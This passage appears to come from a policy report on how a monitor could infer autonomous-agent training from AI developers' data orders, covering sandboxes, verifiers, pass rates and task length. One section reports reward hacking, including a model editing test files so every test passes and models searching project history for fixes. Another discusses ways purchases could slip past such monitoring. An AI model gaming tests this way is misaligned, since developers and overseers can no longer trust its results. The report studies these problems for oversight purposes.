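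Linked applications are stronger evidence of agent training because each extra application costs money and a narrow product needs few. For example, a customer-service assistant has to look up orders and issue refunds, so its maker has little reason to pay for a calendar, a payroll system and a folder of board minutes.

But programmers also work in several programs at once. A founder told Barber and Denain that coding environments were becoming more like an engineer's working day, with the code host GitHub, the planning tool Linear and a code editor. The maker of a coding assistant could easily order all three, plus a chat program. As with the software on a single machine, the range of jobs the applications cover is more informative than their number. A buyer that linked GitHub to payroll and a legal archive would more likely be training a general agent, but it could also be a firm that makes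 narrow tools for many professions.

A buyer can also link applications itself. It could order a mail program from one vendor and a spreadsheet from another without either vendor knowing they would be combined. Kourabi and Patel think Anthropic requires its vendors to follow specific sandbox frameworks in most fields. They attribute this to the difficulty of managing so many suppliers, but shared formats should also make separately purchased applications easier to connect. A monitor would have to look at a buyer's orders together over a year or more to see that they formed a simulated office.

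### State that outlasts a session

Most published environments reset between attempts. In Surge's support desk, changes to orders, tickets and stock levels last only until the attempt ends, and the next attempt starts from the original data. This suits an assistant that deals with one request at a time.

An order could also ask for a sandbox that keeps its state over several simulated days. The model might work in a simulated office on Monday, and on Tuesday find its emails answered, its unfinished jobs still waiting and one of Monday's mistakes causing trouble. The simulated week would count as one attempt, and the office would reset only at the end. A model that fills in function arguments has no use for this, and neither does a coding assistant that starts each request afresh. It is useful practice for a model that will have ongoing responsibilities, so the feature should be much more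 common in orders for autonomous agents. This is an inference from the feature's purpose, because nobody seems to have counted how often either kind of buyer requests it. An exception would be an assistant that remembers its regular customers, which is a lawful use of the feature.

The word "persistent" in an order could easily mislead a monitor, because vendors and engineers use it for state that merely lasts from one action to the next. Huang and colleagues, for example, call edited files and installed programs persistent in sandboxes that typically last about 17 minutes, with only about one in a hundred lasting more than three hours. DeepSeek's platform also saves unfinished attempts when another job takes over the training chips, then resumes them later. This avoids losing the computing already done and is unrelated to what the model will eventually be used for.

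The ability to copy a sandbox mid-task is also weak evidence of autonomous agent training, because it could make training cheaper for a coding assistant as well as for a general agent. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) reports that standard containers can't be duplicated while running and presents a way to do it, so that an agent can explore several continuations from the same point. *CUA-Sandbox* (2026) offers a comparable function for web and desktop software. A monitor would learn more by checking whether work from one simulated day is still there the next.

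### Agent training without an order for sandboxes

A developer can get much of this material free. In July 2026, the AI company Prime Intellect put 23 public collections, with about 365,000 tasks in total, into a common format. Its *Scaling Agentic RL* lists roughly 198,000 software-engineering tasks, 28,600 command-line tasks and 137,600 web-search tasks, along with about 135,000 ready-made container images, the stored files from which containers start. The example run trains GLM-4.5-Air on one of the software collections in two days, using six servers. Prime Intellect also runs the Environments Hub, a public catalogue of more than 400 environments, and has offered cash for additions. According to The Decoder's *Prime Intellect launches an open platform for reinforcement learning environments*, the company was looking for environments that support long-running tasks, among others.

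The web-search tasks show that data can be used to train an agent even if the order doesn't include an environment. Nearly all of these tasks consist only of questions and a way to score the answers, and the developer supplies the search tool. On an invoice, a few thousand such questions would look like a file of static records, but the model might search dozens of pages during training before answering one.

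Language models can also write the environments. *InfiniteWeb* (2026) reports that generating a working website costs about $1.93 in computing, around one ten-thousandth of the reported price of a clone. *Weblica* (2026) used a coding agent to make 2,560 training sites with 44,227 tasks. *Tev* (2026) used coding agents once to write ordinary programs, which then generate each environment for long tasks in about 30 seconds of processor time.

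Some evidence suggests that automatically built sites work for training. In *WebAnything*, Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 244 websites from their addresses without manual work on each one, then trained a small Qwen model on 5,856 recorded sessions. The model's success rate rose by 9.9 percentage points on REAL, a public test that uses copies of 11 well-known sites, and by 13.3 points on another test of web tasks.

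Cheap environments have defects. *WebHarbor* (2026), which has people check its reconstructed sites, notes that coding agents alone don't guarantee that a site looks accurate or has realistically deep workflows. A lab researcher told Barber and Denain that what everyone does is "vibe code a buggy website which isn't useful", meaning that they let a model write it with little checking. Free tasks have similar problems. Only 2,232 of the 4,703 coding tasks in one collection passed when Prime Intellect tested them. Mechanize, a vendor, estimates that RL uses about $2,400 of computing per task, so a free task that teaches the model nothing can still be expensive. This helps explain why labs still pay for good clones.

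Much coding work does not need containers. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave each task a private folder and used basic Linux functions to keep the model from reaching anything outside it. This took about 5 percent of the storage and a quarter of the preparation time that containers need. On a public set of bug repairs, RL raised a small model's score from 5.8 to 9.2 percent with this method and from 5.2 to 8.6 percent with containers. A somewhat larger model rose from 7.0 to 11.8 percent without containers and from 7.8 to 12.4 percent with them. The method suits Python projects with simple requirements, but tasks that depend heavily on the operating system still need containers.

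Developers can even train an agent without the application. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025), a language model reads each action and writes what an office program would have returned. Training on these simulated responses raised a model's score on tasks that span three office applications from 27.3 to 34.5, a better result than training in the real environment produced. *CUA-Sandbox* argues that such simulations leave out hidden data and real side effects, and that faithful training still requires running the actual software. For example, a simulated mail program might report that it had sent a message but later show an inbox with no trace of it.

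The machines that run sandboxes may not appear in a data order either. *Sandman* (2026) lists E2B, Modal and Daytona among the services that create and run sandboxes on request, and a payment to one of them would resemble any other cloud-computing bill. DeepSeek runs its own sandbox platform. Kourabi and Patel point out that Google has even less need to buy clones of office software because it already owns Docs, Sheets, Slides, Drive and Maps.

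## Automated verifiers

A stateful sandbox keeps the results of a model's work, but a developer still needs a way to score them. Chakra's *RL Environments Are Worthless* argues that a replica of the delivery service DoorDash "means nothing to a lab" without realistic data and good tasks, and every task needs a verifier. An order that includes verifiers shows that the buyer wants to score many attempts without paying people to read them. It doesn't show what the model is for, because developers need verifiers whether they are training a model to solve equations or to run an office.

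### How a verifier reaches a score

The simplest verifier compares a model's answer with a stored one. If the task is to multiply 17 by 23, a program finds the final number in the response and checks that it is 391. The structural check for function calls works similarly, comparing the model's call with a stored call. A developer guide from NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and trains its own models, lists valid JSON (the text format of the Lisbon record) among the things a program can check. Checks like these don't need a sandbox.

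Code repairs need unit tests, which are short programs that run part of the code and check the result. Suppose an online shop crashes when a customer orders zero items. One test places such an order and checks for an error message. It fails on the broken code and must pass after the repair. Other tests, which order one item or apply a discount, already pass and must keep passing, so a model can't fix the crash by deleting the order form. SWE-bench Verified, a public set of bug repairs, labels the two groups FAIL_TO_PASS and PASS_TO_PASS, and a specification for coding tasks may use the same labels.

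For work in office software, a verifier can inspect the final state. In the ticket tracker, it would check that exactly one new ticket exists, that this ticket describes the broken login page and belongs to Priya, and that the other 40 tickets haven't changed. The check is the same whether the model typed commands or clicked buttons. Huzzle Labs, a vendor, describes some of the computer-use tasks in its catalogue as "graded on the end state".

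A market analysis or a letter to a patient has no single correct result, so a second language model scores it against a rubric. The rubric might give three points for the right revenue figure and two for naming the main risk. Specialists often write these rubrics. Patel and Kourabi (2025) report in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* that OpenAI had more than 260 physicians write them for a test of medical answers. They also report that Alibaba combined fixed rules with model judges to train Qwen-3 in more than 20 fields, and that only some of the judges had a reference answer to compare with.

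Verifiers can also give partial credit. In an example from NVIDIA's guide, a coding agent earns 0.1 for choosing the right tool, 0.3 for passing some of the tests and 1.0 for finishing, and loses 1.0 for an unsafe action. The guide recommends starting with a simple score of 1 or 0, because a model that earns many small rewards may learn to collect them without doing the task.

### From 450,000 code changes to 21,336 tasks

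Programmers have already written tests for millions of bugs, and a developer can turn those tests into verifiers. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at the cloud company Nebius did this using projects from GitHub.

The collection began with about 450,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project), each linked to a reported problem. They came from more than 30,000 projects that were mostly in Python and had licences allowing wide reuse. A pull request was kept only if the project had accepted it, it resolved a single problem, and it changed between 1 and 15 files, including both tests and other code. About 153,400 pull requests met these conditions.

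Software then split each change into a solution patch, which contains the programmer's repair, and a test patch, which contains the new or altered tests. A model that attempts the task gets the problem report and the project as it was before the repair. The test patch is the verifier, and the solution patch shows that the problem can be solved.

Getting thousands of old projects to run was harder. A language model read each project's installation notes, wrote as many as three sets of setup instructions, and revised them when they produced errors. It produced working instructions for at least one task in only 31 percent of the projects.

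In the last check, software ran the test patch before and after applying the programmer's repair. At least one test had to fail beforehand, and every test had to pass afterwards. This left 21,336 tasks from 3,468 projects, or fewer than 5 for every 100 original pull requests.

These conditions show that the tests accept a correct repair, but a wrong repair might pass them too. Badertdinov and colleagues therefore trained a language model on human ratings to predict whether a task's tests were sound. On examples not used in training, it matched the human label 67 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for always guessing the more common label, so a buyer that needs reliable tests still has reason to pay people to inspect them.

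Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026) have since expanded the method in *SWE-rebench V2*, narrowing about 580,000 candidates to 32,079 tasks in 20 programming languages. They ran each project's full set of tests, repeated the run three times to remove tasks with unstable results, and kept a problem report only if three language models all found it clear enough. The release, all of it free, also includes more than 120,000 tasks with installation instructions but no ready-made containers.

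Kourabi and Patel expect that the large labs use a similar automated process. They report that DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub. They also describe SWE-smith, a complementary method that puts bugs into working projects and keeps the bugs that break at least one existing test. A developer with such software could order only private code and make the tasks and verifiers itself. The order itself would look like a purchase of ordinary text for a coding model.

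### Why the model has to fail some of the time, but not always

The earlier example of RL, with 64 attempts at a pivot table, weighted each attempt by its distance from the average score. A widely used method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) adds a division. For each attempt in a group of attempts at the same task, it calculates an advantage:

```
advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation
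```

Dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards in the group vary, gives a rare success a much larger advantage than a common one. With 2 successes in 64 attempts, the mean reward is about 0.031 and the standard deviation about 0.174, so each success gets an advantage of about 5.6 and each failure about −0.18. With 32 successes in 64, the advantages are 1 and −1.

If all 64 attempts fail, or all 64 succeed, every reward equals the mean, so the fraction's numerator and denominator are both zero. The formula is then undefined, but *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes that standard software sets the advantage to zero, so the model learns nothing.

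How often this happens depends on the pass rate, *p*, which is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and on the number of attempts in the group, *G*. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, give the chance that a group contains both successes and failures:

```
1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G
```

The two terms after the 1 are the chance that every attempt succeeds and the chance that every attempt fails. This table shows the formula's value for several pass rates.

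| Pass rate | Mixed group in 16 attempts | In 64 attempts | In 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8% | 27% | 47% |
| 2% | 28% | 73% | 92% |
| 10% | 81% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 70% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 98% | 28% | 73% | 92% |

The second row shows why several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed set their minimum success rate at 2 or 3 percent. At 2 percent, a developer has a 73 percent chance of at least one success in 64 attempts and a 92 percent chance in 128. A developer that makes fewer attempts needs easier tasks. NVIDIA made 16 attempts per task for much of the training that *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes. With 16 attempts, a task with a 2 percent success rate is useful only 28 percent of the time.

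One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70 percent of the time. The table shows that such a task still produces mixed groups almost every time, so the reason is probably that the model has more to learn from harder tasks. The same interviewee would include some tasks with a 0 percent pass rate, because pass rates rise during training and these tasks become learnable later. Another warned that a task at 0 percent may be impossible, unless a person has solved it without seeing the answer.

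A buyer with detailed rubrics that give partial credit can use tasks that its model never completes. If none of 64 attempts finishes a task but some satisfy three of its ten checks and others only one, their rewards still differ, and the formula can use the differences.

Researchers have found other ways around the problem. The method in *DAPO* (2025) keeps sampling tasks until it has a full batch in which every task has both successes and failures, which takes extra computing. Xia and colleagues train a second model to write hints for tasks on which every attempt failed. This model works from one of the failed attempts and a reference solution, so an RL buyer may want reference solutions too. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) ranks failed attempts by how closely the model's internal activity resembles its activity during successful ones. The ranking needs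 no verifier once the developer has a stock of scored attempts. If such methods become routine, buyers may stop asking for a minimum pass rate.

### Clauses that suggest RL

A required pass rate means little unless the contract also names a model, since a task that one model fails may be easy for another. Turing reports in *Building a Hard Tier RL Task Suite for Real World Codebase Exploration* that it tried each task ten times on a model it had agreed on with the customer, then adjusted tasks of the wrong difficulty. The project produced more than 5,000 attempts, enough to try 500 tasks ten times each.

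The wording of such figures varies. Huzzle Labs lists a set of TypeScript coding tasks at "Pass@8 11–37%". Pass@8 usually means the chance of at least one success in eight attempts, which would put the single-attempt pass rate at about 1.4 to 5.6 percent, close to what Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted. But a monitor would have to ask whether Huzzle Labs uses the term this way, because the catalogue also mentions graded rewards and averages over eight trials. The figure could therefore be an average score, in which case the tasks would be much easier.

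A minimum pass rate is better evidence of RL than a maximum. Benchmark builders want tasks that current models often fail, so a maximum of, say, 30 percent suits a benchmark as well as training. A benchmark can also include tasks that no model has solved, provided a person can solve them, so a buyer that refuses such tasks probably intends to train on the ones it accepts. A buyer training by imitation also has little reason to set a minimum, because one good recording is enough to learn from, even if the buyer's model would never have produced it.

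Contracts may also require that verifiers resist *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. Patel and Kourabi give the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 Anthropic model that sometimes edited the test file so that every test passed. A model can also search a project's history for the later change that fixes the problem. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment, although newer models reward hack less.

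GRPO shows why RL buyers worry about verifiers that reward cheating. Suppose one of 64 attempts repairs a bug and three others pass by altering the tests. These four score 1 and the rest score 0, so each of the four gets the same advantage of about 3.9, and three-quarters of the positive reinforcement goes to cheating. The next group will probably contain more of it. A buyer of worked examples can read them and discard the bad ones before training starts. In RL, the attempts don't exist yet when the vendor delivers, so the buyer has to set requirements for the verifier itself.

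Weak verifiers are common even in well-known collections. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) found that 28.5 percent of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified had tests that accepted an incorrect repair, as did 25 percent of 20 tasks from R2E-Gym, a training collection. Among tasks that people rated equally difficult, models' success rates were about 14 percentage points higher on those with weak tests. The samples are small and Rajan worked alone, but the finding fits complaints from people who buy environments. Auriel W, who has worked on RL for Google's Gemini models, tells vendors in *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)* that "your broken harness is actively making the model worse."

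Turing's reviewers therefore checked each task for "reward-hackability", sound verifiers, realistic instructions and a coherent reference answer. A related clause requires the vendor to hide the tests from the model until its attempt is over and to remove later changes from the project's history. In imitation training the model doesn't attempt the tasks, so this clause has no purpose unless the buyer also wants to run a model on them. But benchmarks need the same protection, and Rajan found the same weakness in a benchmark as in a training set.

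The number of tasks helps separate training from testing. Badertdinov and colleagues built a benchmark from 294 of their 21,336 tasks and offered the whole collection for training. At the $200 to $2,000 per task that Barber and Denain report, 5,000 tasks would cost $1 million to $10 million, which is a lot to spend on a test. But a small order doesn't rule out RL. Patel and Kourabi note that one stage of Qwen-3's training used fewer than 4,000 questions, chosen to be as hard as the model could handle. Imitation datasets are often far larger than RL datasets, so a high count suggests RL only if each item comes with a verifier.

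An order for several thousand tasks with hidden tests and a minimum pass rate on a named model is very probably for RL. This inference is based on how RL works, since no one has published a count of such clauses in actual contracts. These terms also don't indicate what the buyer is training the model to do.

### RL without agents

*Nemotron 3 Super* shows how widely developers use verifiers. NVIDIA reports that the model trained with 21 verifiers and 37 datasets, generating about 1.2 million rollouts. Some rollouts involved customer-service conversations, command-line work and code repair. Others covered mathematics, science questions, logic puzzles, following instructions, reading long documents, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. An inspector who saw invoices for all 21 verifiers would know that NVIDIA was doing a great deal of RL, but most of these subjects have nothing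 to do with autonomy.

NVIDIA also found that training in one environment at a time badly damaged the model's other abilities, while training in all of them together gave steady gains. A company with one lawful product therefore has reason to buy verifiers for subjects unrelated to that product, if only to keep the model's other abilities from getting worse. The list of subjects for a newer model, in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), includes office and productivity work alongside mathematics, safety and chat. A monitor trying to infer the developer's ambitions from these subjects would see office tasks as one item among many.

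Function calling, the simplest form of tool use, is now also trained using RL with verifiers and difficulty limits. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, started with 63,000 single-turn examples, some from a descendant of the APIGen data. Cleaning the set and removing requests that were too easy or too hard for the model left 2,300. Even then, only about a fifth of the requests gave the model anything to learn from, and it always got many of the others right. A vendor selling function-calling data to such a buyer might well have to promise a pass rate within a set range, even though the buyer would still be training a model to fill in arguments.

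Tests of finished models use the same verifiers. A builder of simulated workplaces says in Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat* that rubrics and unit tests "can be used either for evals or for training". A company that never trains a model might buy a few hundred tasks with hidden tests to choose a coding assistant to license.

### Agents without verifiers

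A developer can also train an agent on recordings alone. For Nemotron 3 Super, NVIDIA recorded other companies' models doing programming jobs in command-line tools such as OpenAI's Codex. The jobs included about 15,000 tasks that started from an empty folder, 10,000 in web development and 3,000 repairs to existing projects. For the repairs, NVIDIA told the models not to run the unit tests, so it didn't have to prepare a separate container for each one. It then filtered the recordings and trained its own model to imitate them. A vendor could sell such recordings without any tests or sandboxes, and a model trained on them would learn to carry out a long job by itself.

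Imitation data can have difficulty limits too. For customer service, NVIDIA simulated 16 conversations for each scenario and had a language model judge them. It dropped the scenarios in which all 16 succeeded or all 16 failed, and kept the successful conversations from the rest. This produced 279,116 conversations for imitation, chosen by much the same rule an RL buyer would use, so if NVIDIA had ordered them from a vendor, the contract might have looked like one for RL.

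Recordings can also supply the rewards for RL. NVIDIA's PivotRL method finds the moments in recorded expert work where the model's next action is uncertain. The model proposes an action, and the training software rewards it for choosing something similar to what the expert did, so no verifier has to judge the finished job. NVIDIA applied the method to programming, web search, command-line work and customer service, because practising whole jobs took a lot of compute and plain imitation often made the model worse at other things.

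Smaller developers have more reason than large ones to depend on recordings. A founder told Barber and Denain that labs behind the leaders tend to prefer supervised fine-tuning, because large-scale RL is hard to build and "it's easy to throw stuff into your SFT mix". A monitor watching for pass rates, hidden tests and protection against reward hacking would therefore be more likely to notice a leading lab than a smaller developer breaking the rule with recordings.

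## Task length

In the simulated-company order from the opening example, each task would take a skilled employee a full day. Length seems to be better evidence of agent training than a sandbox or a verifier, because filling in a function's arguments takes far less time than that. But vendors and researchers measure length in at least four units, and a task that is long in one can be short in another.

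### Hours, steps, tokens and running time

Skilled-human time is how long the task would take a person skilled in that kind of work. A step is one model turn, which may contain several tool calls. Tokens measure the text the model reads and writes. Machine running time is how long it takes to run the programs the model starts.

The figures for these three invented tasks are only illustrative.

| Task | Skilled person | Tool calls | Tokens | Machine running time |
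|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve a hard competition problem in mathematics | 2 hours | 0 | 40,000 | none |
| Copy 80 addresses from a scanned list into a customer database | 1 hour | 400 | 300,000 | a few minutes |
| Retrain a fraud detector on last month's payments | 20 minutes | 5 | 6,000 | 30 hours |

A limit of 100 tool calls would catch only the clerical copying, and a limit of one day's running time would catch only the fraud detector, which needs the least human work of the three.

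Real measurements diverge almost as much. Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Agents*, tested eight models on 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law. The professionals whom Mercor hired to build the simulated firms for these tasks estimated that a task would take 1.82 hours on average. Four of the models show how far the other measures depend on who attempts it:

| Model | Steps per task | Tool calls | Tokens | Tasks passed |
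|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19 | 27 | 467,000 | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 35 | 45 | 1,042,000 | 23.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54 | 55 | 5,315,000 | 24.0% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 92 | 91 | 1,620,000 | 4.0% |

Kimi K2 Thinking has a high average partly because it often repeated itself until it reached the 250-step limit, which ended 30 percent of its attempts. A vendor could make its tasks look long by measuring them with a model like this one.

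The training method also affects the number of steps. Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026) reports that one choice of training formula raised a model's turns per task from 21 to 32, while the text it wrote per turn fell from 834 tokens to 588, so the total text per task grew only about 7 percent.

Token counts are also ambiguous because a model usually rereads the whole conversation before each step. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, the transcript after 50 steps is 50,000 tokens long, but the model has processed 1,275,000. Vidgen and colleagues count everything the model receives at every step, which is why Claude Opus 4.5 could use 467,000 tokens on a task and write only 8,500 of them. Mercor's training guide, for the same kind of task, gives the length of an attempt as 2,000 to 128,000 tokens. An order for "500,000-token tasks" could therefore mean tasks of very different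 sizes.

The time a skilled human needs for a task doesn't depend on the model, but someone has to estimate it or measure it by timing people. Vidgen and colleagues asked experts who were new to the tasks to complete 96 of them from scratch. The estimates for these tasks averaged 1.70 hours and the actual times averaged 1.37 hours, so the estimates were about a quarter too high. The paper gives 33 percent, which does not follow from those two averages. An error of this size would matter only for orders close to a threshold.

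Differences in running time can skew training toward fast programs. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2026) trained a small model to write programs that themselves train models. In the usual setup, many attempts run at once and the model learns from each as it finishes. A one-minute program can finish 60 times while an hour-long program finishes once, so the model learns mostly from the quick ones. On one text-classification task, it settled on a program that ran in under a second and scored 0.64, although a slower one scored 0.65. Yang and colleagues corrected this by multiplying each update by the time its action took. A buyer without such a correction has reason to cap running time in its orders, even if it wants tasks that are long in other ways.

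### Long tasks on sale

Data vendor Scale AI's catalogue, *Frontier Training Data. Ready Today*, includes a set of tool-use tasks that each require 50 to 100 tool calls. It also offers training data from freelance projects in graphic design, audio and music, animation, video production, game development and interactive web work. A freelance animation could easily take a person several days, but the catalogue gives no human completion times for either product.

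Another set in the same catalogue trains agents to notice missing or conflicting information and ask a question before acting. This skill suits an assistant that works closely with its user, but an agent that works alone for a day also needs it, so a monitor could not infer the buyer's purpose from this set.

Researchers have trained on longer tasks than these. *KLong* (2026) describes training for tasks that involve long-running experiments and produce more text than the model can take in at once (its context window). *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), a test, uses another unit, stages, and one of its legal tasks has 70. Public descriptions of training tasks rarely state how long a person would need, so a monitor that set its threshold in hours would have to require vendors to time people doing the tasks or at least provide estimates.

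Price is an imperfect guide to task length, although longer tasks usually take longer to write and check. According to Barber and Denain, the rare tasks priced at $20,000 involve especially complex software engineering. A researcher at a newer lab told them about contracts worth $300,000 to $500,000, which would buy between 150 and 2,500 tasks at the usual $200 to $2,000 each.

But exclusive rights multiply a task's price by four or five without making the task longer. A $400 task sold exclusively would cost $1,600 to $2,000, as much as a far longer task sold to several labs. A short task with a verifier that resists cheating may also cost more than a long one with a loose rubric. A monitor can use price to choose which orders to inspect, but still needs to sample the tasks.

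### What a task costs to train on

Long tasks also cost more to use, because every attempt takes more computing. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, worked out the cost for the vendor Mechanize in August 2025:

```
one attempt:    500,000 tokens × $15 per million  =  $7.50
one group:      64 attempts × $7.50               =  $480
lifetime use:   5 training runs × $480            =  $2,400
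```

The $15 was the price xAI charged customers for text written by its model Grok 4. Erdil and colleagues treat it as the cost of computing because xAI could have sold the same capacity to customers. They base the 64 attempts on the training of DeepSeek-R1 and assume five runs, which they call a conservative assumption.

The 500,000-token figure was a forecast. An attempt at a task from SWE-bench Verified, the public set of bug repairs, took about 20,000 tokens, and an attempt at one of the newest training tasks took about 100,000. Erdil and colleagues multiplied the 100,000 by five because Epoch AI had found that transcripts were growing about fivefold a year. With 100,000 tokens instead of 500,000, the same calculation gives $480 per task.

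Mechanize concluded that labs would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task, because a poor task costing $100 would waste $2,400 of compute. Mechanize sells carefully made tasks, so it benefits if labs accept this argument. Most of the prices Barber and Denain heard were lower than the forecast.

Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, gave a lower estimate of $10 to $1,000, guessing that an attempt at a hard software task costs $0.10 to $1 and that a lab makes 100 to 1,000 attempts. A commenter pointed out that 500,000 tokens is not especially high for hard software tasks, which often use millions. Greenblatt answered that labs also train on many smaller tasks, and that a company can easily charge customers three times what the computing costs it. Dividing Mechanize's $2,400 by three gives $800, which is within his range.

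Both estimates imply that computing costs rise with the length of the transcript, so a developer pays more for longer tasks both when buying them and when training on them. A maker of a narrow product therefore has some reason to avoid tasks longer than its product needs. This makes very long tasks stronger evidence of agent training than they would be if length added no cost, though nobody has measured how much stronger.

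### Mercor's 1,928 tasks

In September 2026, Mercor published a guide to training an open model on its own commercial tasks, with unusual detail on what such an order can do. The model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, was trained using only RL on 1,928 tasks in consulting, banking and law. Mercor then tested it on the 480 tasks of APEX-Agents. The share it completed on a single attempt rose from 16.11 to 27.29 percent, or about 54 more tasks. None of the training prompts or simulated companies appeared in the test.

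At the usual prices, 1,928 tasks would cost about $390,000 to $3.9 million. Smaller orders may be enough for a large gain. In January, Mercor (2026) used 874 tasks set in 50 simulated companies to train another open model, and nearly doubled that model's score on the same test.

The September guide gives no human completion times for the training tasks. Mercor says they have the same form as the test tasks, so they probably take a professional one or two hours on average. When Mercor trained a smaller model on them, attempts ranged from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens. A common formula weights every token equally, which gives the longest attempts up to 64 times as much influence as the shortest. Weighting each task equally instead raised the smaller model's score by 3.9 points.

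Long attempts can also run out of tokens before the model gives an answer, and these score zero. To make this less common, Mercor's software prompted the model to finish once it had used 80 percent of its token allowance. Adding this reminder in training improved the score by 3.0 points, even though the models did not get it during the test.

Most of the improvement remained when Mercor replaced its own tools with OpenCode, a coding agent that works through files and commands. Both of its trained models also improved on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, so training on office tasks seems to have taught them more general skills.

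Mercor sells the tasks and wrote the test, and it did not train a comparison model on shorter or cheaper tasks. Some of the progress came from repairs to the surrounding software, which raised the smaller model's average reward from 22.74 to 28.69 percent before any training. The before-and-after scores are still good evidence that a purchase of this size can make a model better at office work. They provide little evidence about the effect of task length, because the training and test tasks were about equally long.

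### Seventy-eight recordings

A developer might need only a handful of long tasks to train an agent for long autonomous work, so a tools-only monitor that looks for such tasks might have few to find. In *LIMI*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained the open model GLM-4.5 to imitate 78 recordings of programming and research projects. Sixty of the project requests came from working developers and researchers, and the other 18 from changes to public code. Four doctoral students worked with GPT-5 on each project until it succeeded, while software recorded the whole exchange.

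On AgencyBench, a test with ten large projects, the model's average score rose from 45.1 to 73.5 percent. Training the same model on 10,000 recordings from a public coding collection raised the score only to 47.8 percent, and training it on 260 recordings from another collection lowered the score to 29.2 percent.

The 78 recordings averaged 42,400 tokens, and the longest had 152,000. A length threshold might catch them, but a threshold on the number of items would not. At $2,000 per recording, a comparable order would cost $156,000.

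The result is probably less general than it looks, because the test has only ten projects and they closely resemble the training material. The paper's example request is a plan to build the board game Gomoku in five stages, and Gomoku is also one of the test projects. The average of seven scores from other tests rose only from 42.1 to 45.6 percent, and from 48.7 to about 50 percent when the models could not use the command-line software from training.

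Broader ability seems to take more data. *Data Recipes for Agentic Models* reports more than 100 controlled experiments on choosing training examples for agents, and stresses the variety and sources of the tasks. Its final dataset has 100,000 examples. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on it averaged 44.8 percent across seven agent tests, 3.9 points above the strongest earlier model in the comparison. A developer would probably need a dataset between these two extremes in size, since a general agent has to handle many kinds of work, plus a capable model to start from.

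### Chaining short problems

A developer might also buy short tasks and join them together. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) joined school mathematics problems into chains. In one chain, Weng babysits for 50 minutes at $12 an hour and earns $10. Betty wants a wallet that costs ten times Weng's earnings, already has half the money, and receives gifts of $15 and $30, so she needs $5 more. James then writes a letter with that number of pages to each of two friends twice a week, which comes to 1,040 pages a year. The verifier checks only the last number, but a mistake anywhere in the chain usually makes that number wrong.

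Motwani and colleagues used RL to train a model with 3 billion parameters, first on single problems, then on chains of two, and so on up to five. Its success rate rose from 6.70 to 18.77 percent on chains of four, and from 3.57 to 9.82 percent on chains of five. The training also transferred somewhat to longer chains than the model had practised, since it solved 15.55 percent of the chains of four after training on up to three problems.

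Training on single problems alone was much less effective. The model initially solved 35.06 percent of chains of two problems. Practice on single problems raised this to 39.42 percent, while practice on chains of two raised it to 56.22 percent. Training only on chains of five didn't work, because the model succeeded too rarely to learn from them. A developer aiming for long tasks therefore wants training tasks of varied lengths, so short tasks in a purchase order do not rule out a long-term goal of autonomy.

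These results support the view that a model needs practice on long tasks. But a developer can make long tasks by chaining short ones together, so a monitor reading its invoices would see only ordinary school problems. The experiment involved no tools or stored state, and the trained model still failed nine out of ten chains of five problems. Office tasks would be harder to chain, since the result of each task has to make sense as the start of the next. A stateful sandbox could carry those results over.

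### How far short practice carries

A simple calculation suggests that short practice could go a long way. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake, it completes *n* steps with probability *pⁿ*. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange this to find the length at which the model succeeds half the time:

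```
H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)
```

A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has about an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9 percent, it has the same chance of completing about 693. Training on short exercises that removed nine-tenths of the model's errors would therefore let it complete tasks about ten times as long.

In practice, the steps are not independent. Motwani and colleagues' model solved 82.79 percent of single problems before training. If the steps were independent, it would have solved 68.54 percent of chains of two, nearly twice what it achieved. Sinha and colleagues found a similar decline with an even simpler task, in which they gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best of these got through 15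 turns without a mistake less than half the time.

The models' own mistakes were part of the cause. When Sinha and colleagues put wrong totals into the earlier conversation, the models made more errors later. Models that reason at length before answering did not have this problem. In the 2025 tests, GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single answer. Barber and Denain recount that this kind of reasoning grew out of RL on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. Training on fairly short problems may therefore have removed one obstacle to long work. Sinha and colleagues tested only finished models, so they can't show which training was responsible.

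Nie, Lan and colleagues (2026) directly tested how training on short tasks carries over to longer ones in *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*. Their models processed data tables by choosing between two proposed tool calls at each step, such as sorting rows or removing some of them. A small model trained by imitation on four-action tasks then attempted longer ones. The table gives successes out of 20.

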